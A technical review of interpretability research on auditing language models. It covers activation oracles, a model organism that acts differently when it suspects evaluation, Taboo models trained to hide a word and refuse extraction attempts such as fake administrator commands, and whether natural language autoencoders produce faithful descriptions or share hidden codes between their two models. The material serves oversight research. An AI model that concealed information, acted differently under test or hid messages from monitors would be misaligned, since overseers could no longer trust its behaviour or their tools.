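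The sign depends on more than question format. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the model used it in 99.7% of answers. When the system prompt stated that this was not an evaluation, the rate on the same questions fell to 0.1%. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the model normally used the sign 5% of the time. Steering with a vector pointing towards evaluation raised that rate to about 41%, and steering with one pointing towards deployment lowered it to 0.2%. However, the label follows cues that a prompt is a test question and misses cues that someone is probing the model's intentions, which the original model often mentioned on safety tests.

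The researchers then tried to predict the sign from activations just before the model began to reason. They compared an activation oracle, linear probes and the Jacobian Lens, which resembles the logit lens but approximates the effect of the skipped layers. None of these tools had learned what the sign means. The table gives the AUC of the best version of each.

| Prompts | Oracle | Linear probe | Jacobian Lens |
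|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning problems) | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| EvalAwareBench (tests with varied cues) | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Triggers (prompts that hint at a test) | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

On WildChat, two simpler tools predicted the sign fairly well, while the oracle barely beat chance. The activations at that position therefore contained useful information, and the oracle's poor result is mostly reader error. The comparison is imperfect because the tools used different layers. The oracle read a single layer three-quarters of the way up, while the Jacobian Lens averaged its results over more than half of the model's layers.

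On Triggers, all three tools were close to chance. The target may not yet have judged the prompt at that point, or it may have stored its judgement in a form that none of them could read, and the experiment can't distinguish these two cases. On EvalAwareBench the oracle did better than the probe, so a probe's failure to find information doesn't prove that the information is missing either. The BIG-Bench Hard scores are hard to interpret, because the prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make" and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.97.

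The researchers also asked the same questions with the oracle's fine-tuning switched off, so that Qwen read the vectors without oracle training. The median AUC fell from 0.63 to 0.36 with the question format that had worked best for the oracle, and to 0.58 with the format that worked best for Qwen without the training. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* concludes that oracle training adds at most a small amount.

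## Readers trained on a model that conceals something

Training an oracle on a model that conceals a secret can also make the oracle worse at finding that secret. Bersia and Gaintseva trained oracles on activations from Taboo models, and the oracles became worse at naming the word that their training model was hiding. Karvonen and colleagues instead trained their oracles on activations from original models and only then applied them to fine-tuned copies. An auditor may not have an original, and might therefore train an oracle on the only available model, which might be concealing something, in the hope that the oracle will learn to read that model especially well.

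### Twenty targets and three kinds of oracle

Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned 20 target models from Qwen3-8B, each to hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Cooperative targets learned to give clues without saying the word, and strict targets also learned to refuse attempts to extract it. For each word and style, they trained one target only on this hiding data and another on an equal mix of hiding data and ordinary chat.

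When a user demanded the word, strict targets refused 90% to 96% of the time, while cooperative targets trained on pure hiding data refused at most 2.3% of the time and usually continued with clues or other harmless replies. Nearly all the targets occasionally revealed the word, but none did so in more than 6.3% of its replies in any condition.

The researchers captured activations under five conditions:

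- Hint: the user asks for a clue.
- Demand: the user tries to extract the word, for example with a fake administrator command.
- Neutral reply: the user asks for a hint, but the researchers supply a stock answer such as "Okay, got it."
- Silent thought: the user tells the target to think about the word without revealing it.
- Unrelated: the user asks for something like 15 times 27.

They gave an oracle the layer 18 activations of every token in the target's reply and asked it for the secret word, using about 300 replies per target and condition.

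They compared three kinds of oracle. A base oracle was trained on activations from the original Qwen3-8B, an own oracle on a target that hides the same word as the target it is reading, and a cross oracle on a target that hides a different word. The oracle trained on the moon target is therefore an own oracle when it reads a moon target and a cross oracle when it reads a leaf target. All the oracles were trained on the same questions and answers, which follow Karvonen and colleagues' recipe and include no question about what word a fine-tuned model is hiding.

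### How often each oracle named the word

The effect is clearest for cooperative targets trained on pure hiding data. The table shows the percentage of each oracle's answers that contained the exact word, averaged over the five words.

| Condition | Base oracle | Cross oracles | Own oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 94 | 71 | 35 |
| Demand | 74 | 50 | 18 |
| Neutral reply | 68 | 4 | 0 |
| Silent thought | 82 | 51 | 18 |
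| Unrelated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bersia and Gaintseva report 94%, 71% and 35% as their main result. A caption in the paper describes these figures as averages over all five conditions, but they match the detailed results only for hints. Averages over all five would be 64%, 35% and 14%, which leaves the order of the oracles the same.

They also had Claude Sonnet count close associates as correct, such as "tree" for "leaf". On hints, this raised the scores to 99%, 86% and 51%. So about half of the own oracles' answers were neither the correct word nor a close associate of it, though Sonnet judged only 25 answers for each word.

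The hint results for each word show that the loss depends on which word the oracle's training model was hiding.

| Hidden word | Base oracle | Cross oracles, mean (range) | Own oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 94 | 78 (65–92) | 45 |
| Flag | 96 | 83 (78–86) | 47 |
| Leaf | 90 | 49 (31–67) | 14 |
| Moon | 94 | 82 (77–89) | 46 |
| Wave | 95 | 61 (51–66) | 22 |

For every word, the own oracle did worse than the worst cross oracle. If the hidden word made no difference, the own oracle would come last of the five fine-tuned oracles for all five words only about once in 3,000 tries. Each oracle was trained only once, but a pattern this regular is hard to explain by an unlucky run.

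Cross oracles also scored 23 points below the base oracle on hints, although they were never trained on activations from a model hiding the word in question. For "leaf", this general loss was 41 points, larger than the further 35 points that the own oracle lost.

With neutral replies, nearly all of the loss is general. The captured text is the same for every target and contains no clue to the hidden word, so an oracle has to get the word from the target's state. The base oracle did this 68% of the time and the cross oracles 4%. In this condition, training on any hiding model almost eliminated the ability to read a hidden word, so the own oracles could score only slightly lower than the cross oracles.

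### Mixed data, strict targets and two secrets at once

The blind spot shrank when half of the targets' training data was ordinary chat. On hints from cooperative targets, the base oracle recovered 78%, the cross oracle 73% and the own oracle 66%. The gap between the cross and own oracles fell from 36 points to 7. With neutral replies, the gap was larger, at 18 points, with the cross oracle recovering 33% and the own oracle 15%.

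Strict targets show little sign of a blind spot. With pure hiding data, the three kinds of oracle recovered the word from 44%, 39% and 37% of hints. The own oracle tied with the cross oracles on "book" and beat them on "wave", by 29% to 24%. When strict targets were refusing a demand, almost every score was zero. These zeros are not evidence for or against a blind spot, because the base oracle failed too and the word may not have been available in those activations.

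Bersia and Gaintseva also trained a cooperative target to hide both leaf and moon. Every oracle reads the same vectors from this target, so a difference in their answers can't come from one target being harder to read than another. The table gives the average probability that each oracle assigned to each word after a hint. The fine-tuned oracles in this comparison had trained on targets with pure hiding data.

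| Oracle | Leaf | Moon |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.060 | 0.320 |
| Trained on the leaf target | 0.011 | 0.239 |
| Trained on the moon target | 0.069 | 0.143 |

The leaf oracle gives leaf a lower probability than moon, as the paper claims. The moon oracle also favors moon, giving it twice the probability of leaf, although the paper claims the reverse. The claimed pattern appears only in the changes relative to the base oracle. Training on the leaf target cut the probability of leaf by 82% and that of moon by 25%, while training on the moon target cut the probability of moon by 55% and slightly raised that of leaf. These changes are still good evidence that the blind spot depends on the oracle's training, although even the base oracle could barely read leaf in this target.

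### Was the word in the activations?

Bersia and Gaintseva then tried to find out where the word is lost, using the base oracle as a positive control. It received the same question and the same vectors as the own oracle, from the same tokens and layer, and named the word in 94% of hints. The own oracle's failures on these targets therefore can't be due to missing information or a badly chosen layer or token.

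The base oracle named "book" for 98% of the book target's neutral replies, and a general tendency to say "book" doesn't explain that rate. On the same stock phrases from the moon target, it answered "moon" 85% of the time, so it can have said "book" at most 15% of the time.

The linear probes on the targets' activations provide weaker evidence. They were at least 98% accurate in every condition and at every layer tested, compared with 17% for guessing. But they may have recognised the fine-tuned copies rather than the concept, because activations from all four copies for each word appeared in both the training and the test data. This is a real concern because the probes were still at least 98% accurate on unrelated questions, where the base oracle never named the word.

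Bersia and Gaintseva partly address it by training probes on one style, data mixture and condition and testing them on the others. A probe trained on cooperative targets then has to classify strict copies that were absent from its training data, and they report that accuracy often remained high. This rules out a probe that only memorises individual copies, but it doesn't quite isolate the concept, because the cooperative and strict leaf models were trained on the same kind of leaf clues and could share other traces of those clues.

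A version of the logit lens gives more direct evidence. The researchers subtracted the original model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's and multiplied the difference by the output matrix. For hints from cooperative targets with pure hiding data, "leaf", "moon" and "wave" ranked among the top ten of 151,936 tokens. There is no reason a peculiarity of one copy would point towards the right word. But the lens also missed "book", ranking it no better than chance in the neutral replies from which the base oracle recovered it 98% of the time.

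### Does the failing oracle still contain the word?

The own oracle might fail to extract the word from the vectors, or it might extract the word but fail to output it. To find out which, Bersia and Gaintseva trained probes on the oracles' own activations to identify which of the five words the target was hiding. At layer 33, near the top of the oracle, the probes were about 93% accurate on hints for every fine-tuned oracle and 94% for the base oracle. They conclude that the failing oracle still represents the word.

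These probes have the same flaw as the probes on the targets. The data came from only two copies per word, one cooperative and one strict, and both appeared in training and test. The reported accuracy also covers all five words, while the blind spot concerns only one, but this second problem is limited. The probe on the leaf oracle was right on 93% of about 300 examples, so it made about 21 errors. Even if all of them fell on the 60 examples from leaf targets, the probe would still be right on about 39 of those, or 65%.

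The more serious problem is that the researchers averaged the activations over the tokens of the oracle's answer, which include its guess. If the leaf oracle tends to answer "tree" when it reads a leaf target, a probe can learn to associate "tree" with leaf targets and score well, even if the oracle contains no more specific information.

The results at lower layers suggest that this may have happened. According to the paper, the target's vectors enter the oracle at layer 18. If so, information about the target could reach layer 4 only through the length of the target's reply and the words the oracle has already written, which it reads back in as it continues. Yet the probes were about 98% accurate on hints at layer 4, higher than at layer 33, and 100% accurate on neutral replies. Either the probes were reading the oracle's answer, or the vectors entered earlier than the paper states, perhaps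 after the second layer as in Karvonen and colleagues' recipe. A cleaner test would probe the oracle just before it begins to answer and evaluate the probe on copies left out of its training data.

### Following the word through the layers

To find where the word becomes inaccessible, the researchers applied the logit lens at each layer of the oracles and compared the rank of the hidden word in a fine-tuned oracle with its rank in the base oracle:

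*Δ_ℓ = log₁₀( rank in fine-tuned oracle / rank in base oracle )*

Δ is 0 when both oracles rank the word equally at layer ℓ, and each additional point means that the fine-tuned oracle ranks it ten times lower. At layer 33, for hints from the cooperative leaf target, the median rank of "leaf" was 3 in the base oracle, about 8,800 in the leaf oracle (Δ ≈ 3.5) and 68 in the moon oracle (Δ ≈ 1.4). Δ is small in the early layers, begins to rise around the middle and grows sharply towards the end.

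Bersia and Gaintseva infer that the suppression emerges late, but the curve shows only where the logit lens can detect a difference between the oracles, and that difference may arise earlier. The lens usually can't read a word in early layers, and Δ is also 0 when the word ranks equally low in both oracles. On the unrelated questions, Δ stays near zero for most layers, and at layer 33 the median rank of "leaf" was about 62,000 in the base oracle and 100,000 in the leaf oracle, too low for the lens to read the word in either.

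The ranks also make the hidden word look harder to recover than it was. They come from the same activations as the probes, averaged over the whole answer. At the position where the own oracle writes its guess, the hidden word typically ranked second when it was "book", "flag" or "moon", seventh when it was "wave" and 24th when it was "leaf". An auditor with a short list of suspected words could have compared their probabilities and might well have found the right one.

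### Removing part of the oracle's training

The strongest evidence comes from switching off parts of the oracle's fine-tuning. The fine-tuning consists of a separate set of small weight changes in each layer, known as a LoRA adapter, so researchers can switch off the changes in only some layers. Bersia and Gaintseva did this for six layers at a time, using 20 hints for each word. Switching off the changes in layers 18 to 23 had the most consistent effect. The table compares the resulting probability of the hidden word with the base oracle's probability on the full set of hints.

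| Word | Own oracle, intact | Own oracle, layers 18–23 restored | Base oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Flag | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Leaf | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Moon | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Wave | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.64 |

Flag and moon returned almost to the base oracle's level, while the other three recovered only part of the loss. Removing the changes from the first six layers reduced the probability to almost zero, which shows that the oracle needs some of its training to answer at all.

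This makes it unlikely that the own oracle simply fails to take in the word. Something in its middle layers was lowering the probability of the right answer, and removing it made that answer more likely. Removing the changes from layers 12 to 17 also raised the probability for all five words, which would be odd if the vectors entered only at layer 18. This is another reason to suspect that they entered earlier.

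The researchers tested each oracle only on its own word, so we don't know whether the same removal would also reverse the general loss in cross oracles, or whether the altered leaf oracle would output "leaf" more often when reading a moon target. If it did, the removal would have undone a bias against the word but might not have improved the oracle's reading.

### Confident and wrong, but mostly on strict targets

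An own oracle could also score badly because it is generally unsure. The researchers measured this uncertainty by the entropy of the oracle's prediction at the point where it names the word. Entropy is low when the oracle puts most of its probability on a few tokens and high when it spreads the probability over many.

Own oracles were far more certain than the base oracle. On hints from strict targets with pure hiding data, their entropy was 0.9, compared with 3.8 for the base oracle. When strict targets refused a demand, it was 0.2, compared with 5.7. Yet own oracles missed the word on 63% of the hints and almost all of the demands, so an auditor couldn't have used their uncertainty as a warning. Cross oracles were just as certain, so low entropy is a general effect of training on a hiding model and has little to do with the blind spot for a particular word.

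On hints from cooperative targets, where the blind spot is strongest, entropy rose instead, from 1.9 for the base oracle to 2.5 for cross oracles and 3.1 for own oracles. An entropy of 1.9 corresponds to an even choice among about 7 tokens, and 3.1 to one among about 22. The failing oracle's predictions are less certain here, so this result doesn't rule out uncertainty as part of the cause.

### Did the oracle learn to hide, or to ignore?

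In a forum post from September 2026, Bersia and Gaintseva suggest that an oracle trained on a model that conceals something keeps that model's tendency to conceal. They worry that a fine-tuned version of a model can't be trusted to reveal what the original model would not.

This would be a natural explanation if the own oracles had started from the hiding models' weights, but according to the paper's appendix, they didn't. Every oracle is an adapter on Qwen3-8B, and the oracles differ only in which model supplied the training activations. On that description, no oracle was trained on conversations in which a model hides a word, either. The main text is more ambiguous. It describes an oracle as a fine-tuned copy of the subject model, which could be read to mean that the own oracles started from the hiding models' weights. The vectors alone can't explain the suppression, because the base oracle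 reads the same vectors and names the word.

The setup also fits a simpler explanation, that the leaf oracle learned to ignore traces of the word "leaf". Every activation it receives in training comes from a model that is hiding that word. If fine-tuning left a permanent trace of the word, the trace is present whatever the text is about. The correct answers concern the text and are almost never "leaf", so an oracle that leaned towards "leaf" in response to the trace would lose accuracy, and training would push it to discount the trace. The base oracle was not trained on activations containing the trace, so it never learned to ignore it.

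*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* provides independent evidence that such traces exist. It reports that the tokens most informative about what fine-tuning changed come before the user's message, where activations can't depend on anything the user asks.

Bersia and Gaintseva's data allow a rough test. If the oracle learns to ignore a permanent trace, the blind spot should be larger where the trace is stronger. The trace can be measured by applying the logit lens to unrelated questions, since nothing in those prompts calls for the hidden word. The table compares the word's rank on those questions with the own oracle's shortfall, the number of points by which it trailed the cross oracles on hints. Each rank is for whichever spelling of the word ranked better, with or without a leading space, so chance would give a rank of roughly 45,000.

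| Word | Cooperative, pure: rank | Shortfall | Cooperative, mixed: rank | Shortfall | Strict, pure: rank | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 47,100 | 33 | 38,500 | 5 | 50,700 | 0 |
| Flag | 3,770 | 36 | 37,600 | 2 | 5,687 | 3 |
| Leaf | 734 | 35 | 8,114 | 13 | 70,200 | 4 |
| Moon | 352 | 36 | 20,800 | 6 | 29,900 | 9 |
| Wave | 716 | 39 | 38,900 | 11 | 64,200 | −5 |

The cooperative targets with pure hiding data have the strongest traces and by far the largest shortfalls. Among the mixed targets, leaf has both the strongest trace and the largest shortfall. Book doesn't fit this pattern because it has a large shortfall and no visible trace, but the lens detects "book" poorly even where the base oracle reads it easily. Strict flag doesn't fit well either, because it has a clear trace and a shortfall of only 3 points, although its own oracle gave "flag" less than half the probability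 that cross oracles did (0.20 against 0.46).

The pattern suggests, but not decisively, that the oracles learned to ignore information rather than to hide it. Pure hiding data probably strengthens everything about a target, including any tendency an oracle could pick up. If oracles inherited secrecy, the strict targets should have passed on the most, but they produced the weakest blind spots. The strict targets may have been so hard to read that there was little accuracy left to lose. One check would be to have an oracle trained on the strict leaf target read the cooperative one.

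The own oracles' wrong answers don't look much like concealment of the word either. A cooperative target that avoids saying its word gives a clue instead, so an oracle that behaved the same way should often answer with a closely related word. Own oracles did this for about 16% of hints, and cross oracles for about 15%.

An own oracle that had learned only to ignore a permanent trace should still be able to use a new hint in the target's reply. But the leaf oracle named "leaf" in only 14% of cases with hints, compared with 49% for cross oracles. It must have learned something broader, perhaps to discount any sign of leaves or to avoid the word as an answer.

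### Experiments that would decide

The two explanations predict opposite results if researchers vary the oracle's starting weights and its training activations separately. One oracle would start from the leaf-hiding model's weights but train on activations from the original Qwen3-8B. A second would start from the original weights and train on the original model's activations with a fixed "leaf" vector added to each, so its training would involve no model that had learned to hide anything.

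If oracles inherit a tendency to hide, only the first should have the blind spot. If they learn to ignore a constant signal, only the second should. If both have it, either mechanism is enough to cause it. A simpler test would give the existing leaf oracle activations from the original Qwen3-8B as it talks openly about leaves. If the oracle still couldn't say "leaf", it would have learned to avoid the word regardless of which model the activations came from.

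No other group seems to have published a replication by October 2026, and the result comes from one eight-billion-parameter model, five words and one training recipe. Related work supports using a reader trained on the original model where one exists. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* applied such readers to Taboo versions of four models and recovered the secret word for most of them. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied them to twelve Taboo models that hide moon, ship or snow, and the descriptions stated the word at 14% to 27% of token positions.

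Training on models that hide something doesn't always make a reader worse. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* also trained its readers further on differences between Taboo models and their originals, and one of the tasks was to recover the hidden word. The readers then got better at finding words hidden by models they had not trained on. This result is expected if readers learn to ignore information that never helps them answer, because here the hidden word was the answer. But these readers and their inputs differ from Bersia and Gaintseva's, and training that rewards naming secrets could also overcome an inherited tendency to hide them.

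## Checking a description by reconstruction, repetition and intervention

An activation oracle's answer doesn't show how much of it came from the activation. An NLA has a built-in check. Its second model rebuilds the activation from the description alone, and the remaining error measures how much the description failed to convey. Anthropic introduced NLAs in May 2026, and several researchers have since tested whether a description that allows accurate reconstruction is also true.

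### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make both models from the target model. The describing model, the activation verbalizer, is a complete copy of it. It receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activation in place of one token's input vector. The rebuilding model, the activation reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map turns its own activation at the last token into a guess at the original activation.

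Training minimises the average squared distance between the original activation *h* and the reconstruction *AR(z)* from the description *z*:

*L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²*

The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression to rebuild an activation from its description. The verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions with lower reconstruction error more likely. Both work with activations scaled to length 1, so an NLA, like an oracle, can't report anything that the target encodes only in an activation's length.

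This objective doesn't require the description to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads a text up to the captured token and lists what a language model would have to be "thinking about" there to continue it. The verbalizer learns to write that summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. During later training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's wording close to the style of the summaries. In some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions became garbled even as the reconstructions improved.

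Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar method, in which a second model turns the description back into an activation. Chalnev's interim report, *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, describes the outputs as often plausible but very lossy, and usually guesses about the surrounding text rather than good descriptions of the activation.

### What the score measures

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

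*FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²*

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always outputs the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. With the summaries alone, an NLA typically scores between 0.3 and 0.4, and the trained NLAs in the paper reach 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model, raising the score from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs.

An example shows what such a score leaves out. Suppose an activation has three coordinates. The first is +2 if the text is about law and −2 if it is about medicine. The second is +1 for a formal tone and −1 for an informal one. The third is +1 if the target suspects a test and −1 if it doesn't. All eight combinations are equally common, so the average activation is (0, 0, 0). Guessing this average every time gives a squared error of 2² + 1² + 1² = 6.

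| What the description conveys | Error | FVE |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 0 |
| Topic | 2 | 0.67 |
| Topic and tone | 1 | 0.83 |
| Topic and suspicion | 1 | 0.83 |
| All three | 0 | 1 |

A description that gives only the topic leaves out the one fact an auditor wants, but it still scores 0.67, which is within the range of trained NLAs. A score of 0.83 could mean that the description is missing either the tone or the suspicion. How much a fact adds to the score depends on how far it moves the vector, which may have little to do with its importance for safety.

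The example also shows how false claims can persist through training. Suppose the description gives the topic correctly but wrongly reports no suspicion. An isolated mistake like this raises the error from 2 to 5 if the reconstructor relies on the claim, because it then guesses −1 where the activation has +1. But the two models train together, so if the verbalizer's claims about suspicion are right only half the time, the reconstructor learns to ignore them and the FVE returns to 0.67. If they are always wrong, the reconstructor can learn to reverse them, and the FVE is 0.83, the same as for true claims.

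### Nearly the same score from false descriptions

*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a project from the summer 2026 cohort of the research training programme MATS, tried something close to this with two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B. One started from ordinary summaries by Claude, and the other from statements that Claude was asked to make related to the text but entirely false. Once both were trained, another Claude model judged the claims in 1,000 descriptions against the text.

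| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the summaries | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims true of the text, after the summaries | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims true of the text, after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The false start barely worsened reconstruction, and full training improved the ordinary NLA's reconstructions but made its claims less accurate. These results come from one small model and a fifth of the training documents that Anthropic used, so the percentages may not carry over to larger NLAs.

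The false-start descriptions weren't useless, however. Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, even when it made up everything else. In a side experiment, an NLA whose starting summaries covered only the last token reached an FVE of 0.67, so the quotation may account for most of the reconstruction quality, with the false claims adding little. The false claims may instead vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor learned to use, as in the example where it reverses them, and the post doesn't settle which explanation is right.

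In a related experiment on Qwen3-8B, Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA that took activations from 12 positions and quoted long runs of text scored about 0.8. An NLA can therefore get much of a good score through text inversion, by recovering the input text from the activations.

Training for better reconstruction can even remove useful facts from a description. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions revealed the period in which a book was written, or a plausible method behind the target's answer to a maths problem. On both tests, scores rose early in training and then fell while reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that the NLA replaced this information with details that helped reconstruction more. In the three-coordinate example, when a description has room for two facts,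 including the tone improves reconstruction as much as including the suspicion, so training does not favour the suspicion.

A description can omit a fact because the activation lacks it, because stating it would earn too little reward, or because the NLA hasn't yet learned to state it. Bazzani and Mossing give all three explanations for different tests, and the unexplained variance doesn't distinguish them. A drop in FVE can still indicate that an NLA doesn't suit the model it is reading. When *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reused NLAs on lightly fine-tuned versions of their target models, reconstruction got noticeably worse only for the largest model.

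### Testing for hidden codes

The two models could also share a private code, in which the choice or order of words carries information that a human reader wouldn't notice. To look for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the descriptions and measured how far the FVE fell. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French caused only small drops, which didn't grow over training. The drops were substantial when contradictory claims were removed or the description was compressed to two or three sentences, but both of these rewrites also removed information, so the drops aren't clear evidence of a code.

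Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measures this for a released NLA that reads Qwen2.5-7B. A language model that had taken no part in the NLA's training paraphrased 60 descriptions. The median paraphrase moved the reconstruction by 2.1% of the angle between the original reconstruction and the one for a different conversation. Shuffling all the words moved it by 15.2%. Denamganaï takes the larger figure as a sign that the NLA's two models share a convention about word order, but all readers of English share one, and shuffling also removes some of the text's ordinary meaning. About 5% of the paraphrases moved the reconstruction by more than 25%, and these could not be identified from their text.

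Such rewrites can detect a code in the wording, but not one in the claims. If "the model suspects no test" always means that it does suspect one, a faithful French translation preserves the false claim and the reconstructor still reverses it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) looked for this second kind of code by giving the descriptions to another reconstructor, trained without exposure to the first pair. The texts came from templates, so Dingeto knew which claims were true. In all five runs with standard training, the pair developed false wording that its own reconstructor depended on.

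To measure this dependence, Dingeto changed one claim at a time and counted how often the reconstruction got worse. For claims that carried a code, it got worse in 53% to 89% of cases with the original reconstructor and in 8% to 23% with the independent one. The independent reconstructor still depended on true claims, so it wasn't just worse at reading. These were toy models trained on artificial text, and Dingeto doesn't report such codes in the released Qwen NLA. Testing the false-start NLA from the MATS project with an independent reconstructor would show whether its score of 0.68 depends on such a code.

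### How often the descriptions are wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from descriptions by the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 and compare them with the text. More specific claims were true less often. According to the MATS post, which gives the values from their results, 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% about named entities and 24% about details.

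More reconstruction training helped the descriptions reveal more on several tests with known answers, but the overall rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. A higher FVE also doesn't mean that an NLA's claims are more accurate. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had an FVE of 0.61, below the 0.70 of the MATS project's ordinary NLA, yet its claims were far more accurate. The two groups used different judges and texts, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap in accuracy.

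All these figures concern claims about the input text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, warns that claims about the model's internal reasoning may have the same problem and are harder to verify. The error rate for those claims could be higher or lower. A claim can also be false about the text but true about the target model, as probably happened when descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user before an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian.

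A direct reward for accuracy helps only with claims that a judge can check. Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones, but the judge was told to give neither for claims about the model's inner state. Applying the reward throughout training reduced false claims but made the descriptions vague. For a notice about a Korean language programme offering Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary NLA wrongly named UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the NLA with the added reward described an academic event, "likely university setting". Applying the reward only for the last 50 of 550 training steps made checkable claims substantially more accurate with much less vagueness, though the NLA became worse at naming concepts that the researchers had added to the activations.

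Agreement with another tool is some evidence that a description's broad content is right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the descriptions with the features that sparse autoencoders found in the same activations and found strong agreement, though they say it is hard to measure precisely because a description is often more specific than any feature. For example, a feature for Korean history could support a description's theme without showing whether the description had invented the name of a chronicle.

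### Claims that recur at neighbouring tokens

Auditors can also check whether a claim recurs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on each of the last ten tokens of a text and found that a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared at earlier positions. In practice, they trust recurring themes more than single details.

How much a claim's recurrence should raise an auditor's confidence depends on how often true and false claims each recur. Suppose 28% of claims about named entities are true, and that true ones recur 60% of the time and false ones 30%. A recurring claim would then be true with probability 0.168 / (0.168 + 0.216), or about 44%, which is higher than 28% but still means the claim is more likely false than true. Ten descriptions are also not independent evidence, because the same verbalizer produces them all, with the same tendencies, from vectors that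 share much of their content.

Requiring claims to recur would also discard facts that the target represents only briefly. In the Taboo models, Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions mention the secret word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else. But when the target had made up a fact, descriptions of any token in the invented passage were about equally likely to mention it. If a claim doesn't recur, that therefore counts against it only if the auditor has reason to expect the information at the neighbouring tokens.

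### Deleting or changing a single claim

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the reconstructor only a weak verifier of single claims. If a claim reflects something in the activation, deleting it should make the reconstruction worse, and deleting an invented claim should make little difference. On average, they found that removing true claims raised the error more than removing false ones, and that removing false claims related to the text raised it more than removing unrelated false ones. But the results were noisy on individual transcripts.

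Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstructor doesn't respond to truth, even on average. Words score well when they move the reconstructor's guess towards the activation, and true claims about the text happen to do this most often. Related false claims come next because they are close to the right subject. They think the rate of false claims didn't fall with training because training did little to discourage false claims on the right subject.

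Dingeto tested the released Qwen NLA by changing claims instead of deleting them. The descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Changing a specific claim to a false alternative lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only 2.1% of the 1,517 claims, and by more than 0.02 for 4.2%.

These percentages are lower bounds. In a control where the activation was known to encode a topic, a related test recovered the topic only 28% of the time. If the claim-changing test missed as much, the true figure would be about 7.5% rather than 2.1%. Dingeto thinks most of the specific facts were missing from the activations, because probes recovered them about a third as well as they recovered the general subject. But the target's own output layer recovered such specifics from late layers, so the activations in those layers contained at least some of them, and the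 NLA still didn't depend on them.

Denamganaï had the reconstructor choose which of two descriptions matched an activation. It chose the NLA's description over a description of another conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim falsified, such as "trademark" changed to "copyright", it chose the original only 60.2% of the time (95% interval 47% to 73%), where chance is 50%.

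This comparison assumes that the original description is true, which is doubtful when so many specific claims are false. If the original claim was already wrong, neither version is right, and even a perfect judge of truth could only guess between them. If a fifth of the claims were true before they were altered, a reconstructor that always chose the true claim when there was one, and otherwise chose at random, would score 60%. That fraction is plausible for an NLA of this size, given the accuracy in the MATS project. The low score may therefore reflect the verbalizer's errors as well as the reconstructor's insensitivity.

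Denamganaï's angle measurements don't depend on which version was true. Changing a single token moved the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, which is small compared with the 22 degrees by which the reconstruction already missed the real activation. Light paraphrases that kept every claim but changed more words raised the error by 1.78 degrees on average, while falsifying one claim raised it by 0.06 degrees. An auditor who trusted the version with the lower error would often choose a false claim in the NLA's own words over a true one worded differently.

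### Editing the description to change behaviour

Reconstruction error alone can't show whether the target uses what a description mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore edited descriptions and used the reconstructor to turn the edits into interventions on the target.

They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model usually completed with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

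*Δ = AR(edited) − AR(original)*

*h → h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖*

The second line adds the difference to the target's activation at the line break, and *α* sets the strength. At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, appearing about equally often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the success rate at about 50%. Some completions were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

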